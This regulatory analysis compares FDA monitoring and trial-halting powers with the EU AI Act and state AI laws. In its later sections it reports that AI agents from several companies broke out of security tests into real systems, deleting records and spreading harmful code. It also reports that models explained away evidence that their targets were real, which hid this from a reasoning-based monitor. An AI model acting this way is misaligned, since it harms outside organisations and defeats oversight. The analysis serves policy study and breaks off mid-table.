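Reviewers might also approve a bad answer because they see only what the patient typed. If a man with a heart attack mentions a sore shoulder but not his shortness of breath, advice about muscle strain can look reasonable. A reviewer would have to know what happened to him later to see the mistake.

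Checks for degradation would look for changes in what people ask, what the device answers or how well it performs. A check that compares the present with the past can't reveal an error that was present from the start.

This weakness is a problem for the proposal to accept less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. Less evidence before sale means more undiscovered errors at release, and those errors would become part of the baseline used to check for degradation. Repeat benchmarking has a similar problem because its thresholds also come from the premarket tests. The FDA could reduce both problems by keeping the initial benchmarks strict and accepting more uncertainty only about how people use the device.

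The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the supervising. They could read every conversation, which no team of clinicians could realistically do. But an agent built on the same foundation model as the device might make the same mistakes, so makers would still need people to check a sample of the agent's judgments. None of these methods would show whether patients recovered unless someone linked the conversations to medical records.

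### When another company updates the model

The device maker remains responsible for the finished product even if a supplier changes the foundation model. The FDA asks which contracts and technical controls would help makers detect such updates and respond to them.

A maker could require its supplier to give notice of changes, or pay for access to a fixed version of the model. It could also run a short benchmark every night to catch unannounced changes, an idea Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. The supplier may eventually retire a fixed version, and the maker would then have to move to a newer model. A change plan might cover the move, but its tests would have to be good enough to evaluate a model that didn't exist when the FDA authorised the plan.

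Unannounced updates would also complicate a surveillance order. The order would bind the device's maker, who might not know which version of the model had answered which patient. Investigators would need the model's supplier to keep and share that information.

The FDA suggests voluntary master files as a way to learn more about the models themselves. A developer would give the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to that file in their submissions with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the developer to a company that makes gel capsules for drugs. The company may not want to tell its customers exactly what is in the capsules, but the FDA needs to know.

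The file could describe the model's design, training data and known failures in healthcare, and include a commitment to notify customers of updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

The weakness is that no developer has to file. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A large AI company probably earns little from medical device makers compared with its other customers, and may not want to reveal its training data to win a few more of them. Innolitics thinks disclosure could become a selling point, which seems most plausible for smaller developers that specialise in healthcare.

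### What the comments asked for

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the respondents.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. Hospitals took much the same position on AI devices in general a year earlier. But a device maker that uses another company's foundation model may know little more about that model than the hospital does, so making the device maker responsible without giving it access to information about the model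 would solve only part of the problem.

The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Few people in this debate would object. The disagreements are mostly about which products are risky and what their makers should have to do.

The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation model developers and healthcare systems, addressed both questions in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two axes in principle and asks for clear criteria and worked examples so that two reviewers would place the same device at the same point. It also warns against sharp boundaries, because companies might design products to fall just on the easier side of a line without making them any safer.

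The FDA suggests that software for patients may deserve a higher risk rating because patients can't easily check its output. The Chamber disagrees, arguing that information for a patient to discuss at a future appointment is much safer than advice to change a dose immediately. The distinction is fair, but it depends on patients waiting for the appointment before acting.

It also recommends that the FDA test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and avoid suggesting that software has general "competency". This would clarify what a passing score means. However, users may ask a chatbot about things that none of the tested tasks cover.

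Some patient advocates are more worried about products outside the FDA's reach. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots and AI companions need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. Stricter testing or better monitoring of medical devices would not cover a general chatbot that millions of people consult about their symptoms.

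### Does the FDA need new authority?

Lenz thinks that the proposals for testing before sale fit the FDA's existing processes, but that some of the monitoring may require new powers. Whether it does probably depends on what the agency wants to do with the results.

The FDA can already require a good deal of monitoring through special controls, post-approval studies and surveillance orders, but the 36-month limit on surveillance orders makes them poorly suited to permanent monitoring.

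The FDA would find it harder to act on bad results, since it has no clear power to cancel a 510(k) clearance and needs strong evidence to order a recall. Suppose monitoring showed that a generative device was mediocre, and that the FDA would have refused it with better evidence at the start. The maker would already have its clearance, and the FDA might be unable to withdraw it. A clearance that expired unless the maker supplied good monitoring data would be fairer to patients, but would probably need a new law.

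The FDA would also have difficulty compelling a foundation model developer to cooperate. Innolitics quotes the agency's principle that it regulates medical devices and not generative AI "as such". A company that sells a general model to thousands of customers may not be making a medical device, even if one of those customers uses the model to make one.

The dispute over new powers predates the discussion paper. RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach* describes letters that followed the November 2024 advisory meeting. The trade group AdvaMed wrote that the FDA already had sufficient powers before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI* describes another proposal, which would fill the gap left by the 510(k) by allowing either the FDA or a new national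 board to certify clinical generative AI and later withdraw the certificate.

The Government Accountability Office made a recommendation about the FDA's authority in 2024, and Congress required a report from the FDA in its 2026 appropriations. The FDA does not appear to have published that report, and in August 2026 it still left open whether it would need new legal authority.

### Loosening supervision in stages

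A regulator could also move gradually toward relying more on later monitoring. For example, a state could let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would supervise the AI less closely as it treated more patients.

| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
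| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

This arrangement would be closer to how doctors are trained than the FDA's benchmarks are, because supervision would loosen as experience accumulated. It would also limit the damage while the evidence was weakest. The physician could stop a bad prescription for the 40th patient, but might discover one for the 140th only after treatment had begun. The software would rank high on the FDA's grid for what it does and fairly low for the consequences of an error.

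These samples are small, however. If the physician found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, using a 95% confidence limit. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit would be 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% may be good enough for acne creams, but it would be alarming for insulin, where six dangerous prescriptions in every 1,000 could kill people.

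Counting patients also makes sense only if the software stays the same. If the AI's maker replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, the physician's earlier reviews would apply to a version no longer in use. The state could restart the count after every major update, but a maker that updated its model every few weeks might then never get past the first 100 patients.

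## Monitoring and stopping powers in laws on general AI

A state already licenses the practice of medicine, so it can supervise an AI that prescribes acne cream. Most AI has no such regulator, and in most of the United States a company can sell a program that ranks job applicants, or release a general chatbot, without anyone's permission.

The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, has rough counterparts to both the surveillance order and the clinical hold, though some don't apply yet. California and New York have passed narrower laws that mainly require developers of the largest models to report serious incidents.

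### The European duty to monitor high-risk systems

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in the Act's Annex III, covers AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing. The second covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, including most medical software.

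Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as it is in use. The maker must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*).

The monitoring duty in Article 72 begins without an order and has no 36-month limit, so it could apply to a program through every retraining. It is also vaguer than an FDA surveillance order, which contains a question that the maker must answer under a plan the agency has approved. Article 72 sets no sample size, comparison or schedule, so a maker that did little more than log complaints might claim to comply.

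The Act also gives duties to organisations that use these systems, such as banks and employers. Article 26 requires them to monitor how the systems work and keep the logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the maker and the authorities. By contrast, no general US rule requires hospitals to monitor a program's performance.

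### What the EU has postponed

Almost none of these rules are binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

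Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter of the Act, which the EU did not postpone. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and a system probably cannot be high-risk in law before the definition takes effect. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template for makers. An earlier version of the law would have made the template binding.

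The Act will also exempt many older systems. Suppose that in November 2027 a company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants, and never changes its design. The company can keep selling it without monitoring it, however badly it performs once employers are hiring for different jobs. The duties apply only if the company significantly changes the design, or if the program is meant for public authorities, for which the deadline is August 2030.

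This exemption is based on the assumption that an unchanged product is safe, which causes problems in US device law too. It also gives a company a reason to avoid major improvements to an ageing model, since they would trigger the full set of duties.

### Incident reports and dangerous systems

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The maker has 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone died, and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread infringement. US medical device makers usually have 30 days.

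Under the EU's AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, injuries, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Including rights breaches could make some gradual failures reportable. If a lender's records showed that its credit program had begun to turn down more applicants from one ethnic group, the program's maker might have to report it, even though no single refusal looked wrong. For AI medical devices, the Act requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches, because device law already covers the other incidents.

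The maker must investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule suits software, since a maker could otherwise overwrite a faulty version within minutes. The rule might delay a repair, but a maker that kept a copy of the faulty version would probably satisfy it.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority must evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to suspect that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system. Article 82 allows similar orders against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

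A recall under the Act can mean disabling a system that customers already have. Article 79 corresponds to the FDA's recall powers, not the clinical hold, because it covers products on the market or in use. It already applies, and it is not limited to high-risk systems, but systems have fewer rules to comply with until the high-risk requirements take effect.

National law largely determines the penalty for a company that fails to monitor its system or report an incident. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can fine their makers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company obeys certain orders. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day.

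### Changes planned in advance

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system or its performance do not count as substantial if the maker determined them in advance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements.

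This is the European version of a change plan, and it was written with adaptive models in mind. As in the United States, an alarm that adjusts one threshold within fixed limits would fit such a plan much more easily than a neural network that keeps retraining itself.

The FDA reviews every change plan before it authorises the device. For medical software in Europe, the planned changes would be checked by a notified body, an organisation that governments appoint to assess products. But the makers of most Annex III systems assess their own products. A company that makes hiring software could therefore write its own list of permitted changes and approve it.

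Article 43(4) also does not require each version to be compared with the original or with the best earlier one, so the small losses that Feng and colleagues simulated could accumulate unless the maker caught them through its own monitoring. The Act does separately require makers of learning systems to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next.

### How European device law differs from the American practice

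The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires every manufacturer by default to run a surveillance system for each of its devices, in proportion to the device's risk. Makers of the lowest-risk devices must write a report and update it when necessary. Makers of riskier devices must write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa and at least every year for classes IIb and III.

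The FDA rarely orders studies, and does so device by device. A company selling the same sepsis alert in Europe and the United States would probably have to produce a safety report every year in Europe, even if no hospital had complained. It would have to run a study in the United States only if the FDA required one.

European manufacturers must also tell the authorities about any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of minor incidents that could upset the balance of benefits and risks. These trend reports come closer to catching a slow decline than a report about one patient does, but they still depend on someone noticing the incidents.

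Manufacturers can easily meet a universal monitoring duty with paperwork, and they largely decide what to look for. Without the FDA's order, the duodenoscope makers might never have sampled instruments in use at hospitals. The European approach gives regulators some information about every device, while the American one can provide better information about a few, and a regulator could use both. However, a reform that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would make the periodic reports less frequent.

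### Stopping a test on real people

The nearest European counterpart to the clinical hold is in Articles 60 and 76 of the AI Act, which cover real-world tests of unreleased high-risk systems. A company that wanted to try a new hiring program on real applicants would submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority didn't reply within 30 days, the plan would count as approved, unless national law required an explicit answer. The applicants would have to consent, and the company would have to be able to reverse or disregard the program's decisions. The test could last six months and be extended once for another six months.

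If a serious incident happens during the test, the company must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test. The authority can also suspend or end the test if it learns of a serious incident or thinks the company has broken the conditions. The FDA needs only to find an unreasonable risk, so it can act earlier, before anyone has been hurt and even if the sponsor has followed every rule.

The European Union widened these provisions in July 2026. Article 60 now also covers AI in many regulated products, and a new Article 60a lets countries permit such tests for AI in others, including machinery. Medical device trials must still follow device law. None of these articles was written for a developer testing a general-purpose model on its own computers.

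### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

General-purpose models are roughly what the FDA calls foundation models. The AI Act requires their developers to document them. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

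The European Commission can start by demanding documents and information, under the power described in its *Article 91*. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface, or access to the source code.

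This is stronger than a surveillance order in one way, because the company being checked doesn't choose the assumptions. But the Commission would examine a model at a single point in time, while a surveillance order can follow what happens to users for three years. The Act contains no similar power to make a developer study its model's effects on people.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses such a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

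Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a weakness in market restrictions. Pandit told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a developer can respond by saying it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and is using another. A surveillance order has the same weakness when the version under study is no longer in use.

### The reported investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

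The Commission may soon test how far these powers reach. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said publicly only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

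Both companies had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, which may decide the cases.

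Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers are using for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market. The Act's first article on scope supports this description, since it applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

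The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act partly supports this, because developers must assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

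The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather data on whether the system meets the rules. A test that accidentally reaches another company's computers has left the laboratory, but it doesn't fit that definition well.

The Commission's case seems strongest where the model was already on sale when the developer tested it, since the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on sale. If nobody outside the developer could use the model yet, the wording of the exemption probably favours the developer. The EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

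Even if the Commission clearly won, the result might be only a fine, long after the test had ended. Pandit suggested that regulators could require developers to restrict a model's internet access until they had solved the safety problem. This would work much like a clinical hold. It would also depend on prompt reports, and Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape in May.

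### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, ten times the European threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

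The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody would probably not qualify on that ground. The break-in might qualify if the model deceived its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a catastrophe was materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

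Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Officials can therefore learn something about a model before its release.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

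The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That standard is close to the FDA's for a clinical hold, but the ban would have applied to release rather than testing, and the developer would have been the first to judge the risk. Hochul and the legislature agreed to remove the ban.

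Under these laws, neither state can order a developer to study a released model or to stop a test. The laws may not last, since President Trump directed the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The laws side by side

| Power | Who must act | Trigger | Time limit | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA surveillance order | Maker of a marketed device | FDA order with a stated question | Plan in 30 days, start within 15 months | Seizure, injunction, fines or prosecution |
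| FDA clinical hold | Sponsor of a device trial | Unreasonable risk to subjects | Immediate | Injunction, fines or prosecution |
| EU Article 72 (from December 2027) | Maker of a high-risk system | None; the duty is permanent | As long as the system is in use | National penalties, or AI Office fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| EU Article 73 (from December 2027) | Maker of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | As for Article 72 |
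| EU Article 79 | Company behind a dangerous system | Risk and a breach of the Act | 15 working days at most | Restriction, ban or recall |
| EU Articles 60 and 76 | Company testing a high-risk system on people | Serious incident or breach of conditions | Immediate fix or suspension | Authority suspends or ends the test |
| EU Articles 91 to 93 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Commission request | Set by the Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
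| California | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The larger gap is the lack of a power to halt a test. The missing power to order a study probably affects more people, because so many use released models every day, but the EU has partly filled that gap. The Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose model, and makers of new high-risk systems will have to monitor them from December 2027.

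The AI Act's clearest power to stop tests covers high-risk systems that a company deliberately tries out on people. That power doesn't cover the most capable general-purpose models while their developers test them in-house, and the two state laws don't provide one that does. If the AI Office learned that an unreleased model was attacking a hospital's computers during a test, it could demand documents and perhaps impose a fine later. The police might be able to act under laws against hacking. But no article of the AI Act clearly allows the AI Office to order the developer to stop the test that day.

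## Does the medical device precedent carry over to AI systems in general?

People keep proposing an FDA for AI partly because no regulator clearly has the power to halt a developer's in-house tests, as the FDA can with device trials.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes several calls for AI regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable systems and be able to revoke those licences. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's models, wants an approval system like the FDA's. A drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells a new drug, which costs around a billion dollars, and Hinton thinks AI companies should face a process at least that demanding, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). In December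 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a draft law called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems and would ban the most dangerous ones.

AI Now also quotes opponents of licensing such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who expect it to cause technological stagnation. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) would rather apply existing laws to AI in each industry, and asks who would decide that a model is safe enough.

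Most of this debate is about permission to release a model. Whether powers like the surveillance order and the clinical hold would work for AI in general is a narrower question, and the case that they would rests on five premises:

1. The product is identifiable and has a stated use.
2. The people at risk are identifiable, and a regulator can weigh their risk against the benefit.
3. What investigators observe of one version tells them something about the next.
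4. Someone can observe the outcomes and has to report them.
5. An authority can stop the use quickly, and stopping works.

A surveillance order does not need the fifth premise because it leaves the product in use. A clinical hold depends less on the third premise because it applies to the version being tested.

### A product with no particular purpose

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) sets out the conditions that make FDA approval workable. One is that the FDA reviews an identifiable unit, such as a molecule or a type of implant. Another is that the maker states what the unit is for, so the FDA can test whether it does that.

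A general assistant might draft a lease, explain a blood test and write code, but its maker promises none of these uses in particular. AI Now observes that makers of general systems seldom make claims specific enough to test. It is also hard to say where one product ends and another begins, because customers can retrain a model or build it into an agent that operates other software, and either change can alter the risks. Hess (2026) reports in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in July 2026 the US government was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release, but that it was still unclear which models would count.

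A regulator could instead supervise particular uses of a general model. A company that sells the model as a tool for sorting emergency patients has stated what it is for, and AI Now thinks the FDA's approach fits best at this level. But thousands of products can depend on one model, so a single fault in it could appear in all of them at once. For this reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, recommends requiring approval for the underlying model and a second approval for high-risk uses. AI Now doubts that approval of the underlying model can work, because nobody can list in advance all the harm a general model might do.

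The disagreement matters less for a surveillance order, which needs only a question to investigate. A regulator could ask what share of users who describe the signs of a stroke get advice to call an ambulance. If an assistant handles ten million conversations a day and one in 100,000 describes a stroke, investigators would have 100 cases a day. Confirming a fall in that share from 90% to 85% would take roughly 250 cases, which they could collect in three days, whereas a hospital with ten cases a month would need about two years.

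The lack of a stated use is a much bigger obstacle to approving a general assistant than to studying one. But the regulator would still have to choose the right question to study. It might spend a year studying the assistant's advice about strokes while the assistant gave bad advice about mixing medicines.

### People who never agreed to take part

In a device trial, investigators have a list of the subjects, who have usually consented and may benefit from the device. Outside medicine, the person at risk from an AI system is often not its user. AI Now gives the examples of employers, banks and the police using AI on people with less power. An employer has no duty to a job applicant similar to a doctor's professional duty to a patient.

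This makes it hard to weigh risk against benefit as the FDA does. Suppose a program for ranking applicants saves an employer 1,000 hours of work and wrongly rejects 50 qualified people. When the FDA decides whether to refuse a trial, it considers only the benefits to the subjects and the value of the knowledge. That test would leave out the employer's savings, so almost any error would look unreasonable. A general AI law would need a different rule about whose benefits count.

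Carpenter and Ezell see a deeper problem in estimating the risks of advanced AI. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they have decades of data on how often this happens and what follows. With advanced AI, experts may be able to name a danger without being able to estimate its probability, and there may be dangers no one has thought of. Bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar gap, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

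However, a regulator can act on a danger it has found without having a complete list of dangers. A clinical hold requires only an unreasonable risk in one trial. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite error of imposing the strictest possible rule because someone has imagined a terrible outcome.

Other precedents may better fit the risks to bystanders. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would sort models into hazard levels, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The rules that keep germs inside a laboratory protect its neighbours, who have not enrolled in anything. AI Now suggests financial regulation as a model for risks that spread through the whole economy.

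### Learning about the next model from the last one

The FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients with the same hip implant because the units are alike. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators could pool evidence about AI as easily, because customers modify the same model in different ways. New versions from the developer also make pooling harder, as they do for medical software.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides some direct evidence on how much one version of a model reveals about another. It describes how three of the company's models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Only the newest model stopped after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but said it would need more tests to be confident.

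By September Anthropic had rerun parts of that model's test, and in most of the reruns the model continued the attack, so its good behaviour in the July account may have been luck. The company also simulated the most worrying incident. In the simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

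A regulator who had relied on the figure for Mythos 5 would have badly misjudged the newer models but would have known what to look for. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier models. The kinds of failure seem to change less from one model to the next than their frequency does, which is a reason to give each new version the tests its predecessors failed.

Those tests have limits. Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. The simulation may also be a poor guide to real behaviour, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

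### Records without reports

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, looked at device regulation in its report on AI accountability. NTIA's chapter *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) calls the FDA's database of adverse events "exemplary". It suggests that a similar database could let both AI users and the people they use it on report harm, but warns that loose rules could lead to too many reports.

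The praise is too generous, given that the FDA's database contains almost nothing about most AI devices. Too few reports also seem more likely than too many because, as AI Now notes, people often don't know when someone has used AI on them. For example, a job applicant who gets a standard rejection letter has nothing to report. Medicine also has doctors and insurers who can refuse a product they distrust, and AI Now finds no equally developed safeguard in other fields.

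Even a legal duty to collect evidence may produce little of it. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, for which companies made 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of them. Regulators supervise banks much more closely, receiving hundreds or even thousands of figures on each bank every quarter. US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and Carpenter and Ezell see nothing comparable for AI developers.

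AI developers have one advantage over device makers because they can record almost everything a model does. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to search 141,006 test runs, while the duodenoscope studies took more than three years to produce their first results. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts.

A transcript shows what the model did but not how people were affected afterwards, and someone has to interpret it. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. In September it withdrew that judgement because the models had tended to explain away good evidence that their targets were real. One of its new automatic monitors would have missed the worst incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described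 the target as simulated.

Anthropic published the correction itself and gave METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate. But the arrangement was voluntary, and a less open company could have left the July account uncorrected.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that regulators have strong powers to compel evidence from developers and the companies that deploy their models. This is the closest its plan comes to a surveillance order. The US framework goes further and would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners could read the companies' records without waiting for a report, but they would need enough expertise to understand them, and much of that expertise is in the companies.

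### Stopping a model that people have downloaded

Stopping is easiest when a company runs a model on its own servers, because it can switch the model off for everyone in minutes.

Some developers instead publish a model's weights (its parameters) so that anyone can download and run it. Suppose 50,000 people download a model and researchers then discover that it gives detailed help with attacks on water systems. The developer can delete the file and release a safer version, but the 50,000 copies will still work, and some owners will have modified theirs and shared them under other names. The developer can't recall stolen weights either. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize it, while little besides security and intellectual property law protects a model.

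The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that regulators may have little chance of recalling a released model. It would still require developers, companies that deploy models and websites that host them to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proves harmful. Cloud companies would also have to help remove dangerous models.

These measures would work on people who want to obey the law. A hospital or a bank would probably delete the file, and few individuals have enough computing power to run the largest models without a cloud company. Device recalls also miss some units, but when a recall misses a faulty heart pump, the main person in danger is the patient who has it. The few people who keep a dangerous model may be the ones who intend to misuse it, and if the model can help someone attack a water system, one remaining copy could endanger a city.

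Published weights make a model easier to study, because investigators can keep an exact copy for years that the developer can't change. A surveillance order for such a model could therefore produce good evidence, even though nobody could fully act on it. The last good chance to prevent harm is before publication, so tests at that stage need to be stricter if a company plans to publish the weights than if it will keep them on its own servers.

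### Stopping a model that hospitals need

A model can also be hard to stop because people depend on it. For example, 200 hospitals might use one model to sort scans by urgency, and a new version might make errors that seriously harm two in every 10,000 patients. Because staff are used to the model, switching it off suddenly might cause delays that seriously harm five in every 10,000. If a repair took a week and the hospitals together scanned 100,000 patients in that time, leaving the model on would harm 20 people, compared with 50 if it were switched off.

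A narrower order would probably be better. If most of the errors affected children, hospitals could go back to sorting children's scans by hand and keep using the model for adults. The developer could restore the previous version if it was safer, or stop taking new customers. A clinical hold works a little like this, since people already in the trial still receive care. A regulator could also require hospitals to practise working without the model, as they practise for power cuts.

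The example assumes that someone knows all these numbers. In a real emergency, the regulator might know only that several children had been harmed, and the developer would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the downsides of switching the system off.

A regulator also needs a workable standard for when to act. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic showed US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when the risk was imminent and catastrophic, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Tech Times UK asks in the headline whether 50 people could be put at risk first, and critics accused Anthropic of letting technology firms decide how many deaths were acceptable.

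A high threshold protects companies and their customers from a hasty shutdown. But even the FDA's standard for ordering a recall, which is stricter than its standard for a hold, sets no minimum number of victims. Four infections were enough to halt the EndoBarrier trial. If a law allowed action only against catastrophes, the hospitals in the example would have to rely on the developer, or on medical device law if it covered the product.

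### The security tests of 2026

In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI was first, on 21 July, and Anthropic followed nine days later. In August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave it internet access (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). CBS News called this the third such case in recent weeks (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's models had done the same.

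Anthropic has published the most detail. It eventually found four incidents. In each, the company had told a model that it had no internet access and instructed it to break into a simulated target, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that protect the released versions, which is normal in tests meant to show what a model can do.

The models put at risk the organisations they entered and anyone whose data those organisations held. In one incident, the model downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, harmful code ran on 15 outside systems that nobody had chosen as targets.

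Only some of the factors in the standard for a clinical hold have an equivalent here.

| What the FDA must consider | Equivalent in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|
| Investigators' qualifications | Specialists built the tests, but neither they nor Anthropic knew that the connection was open |
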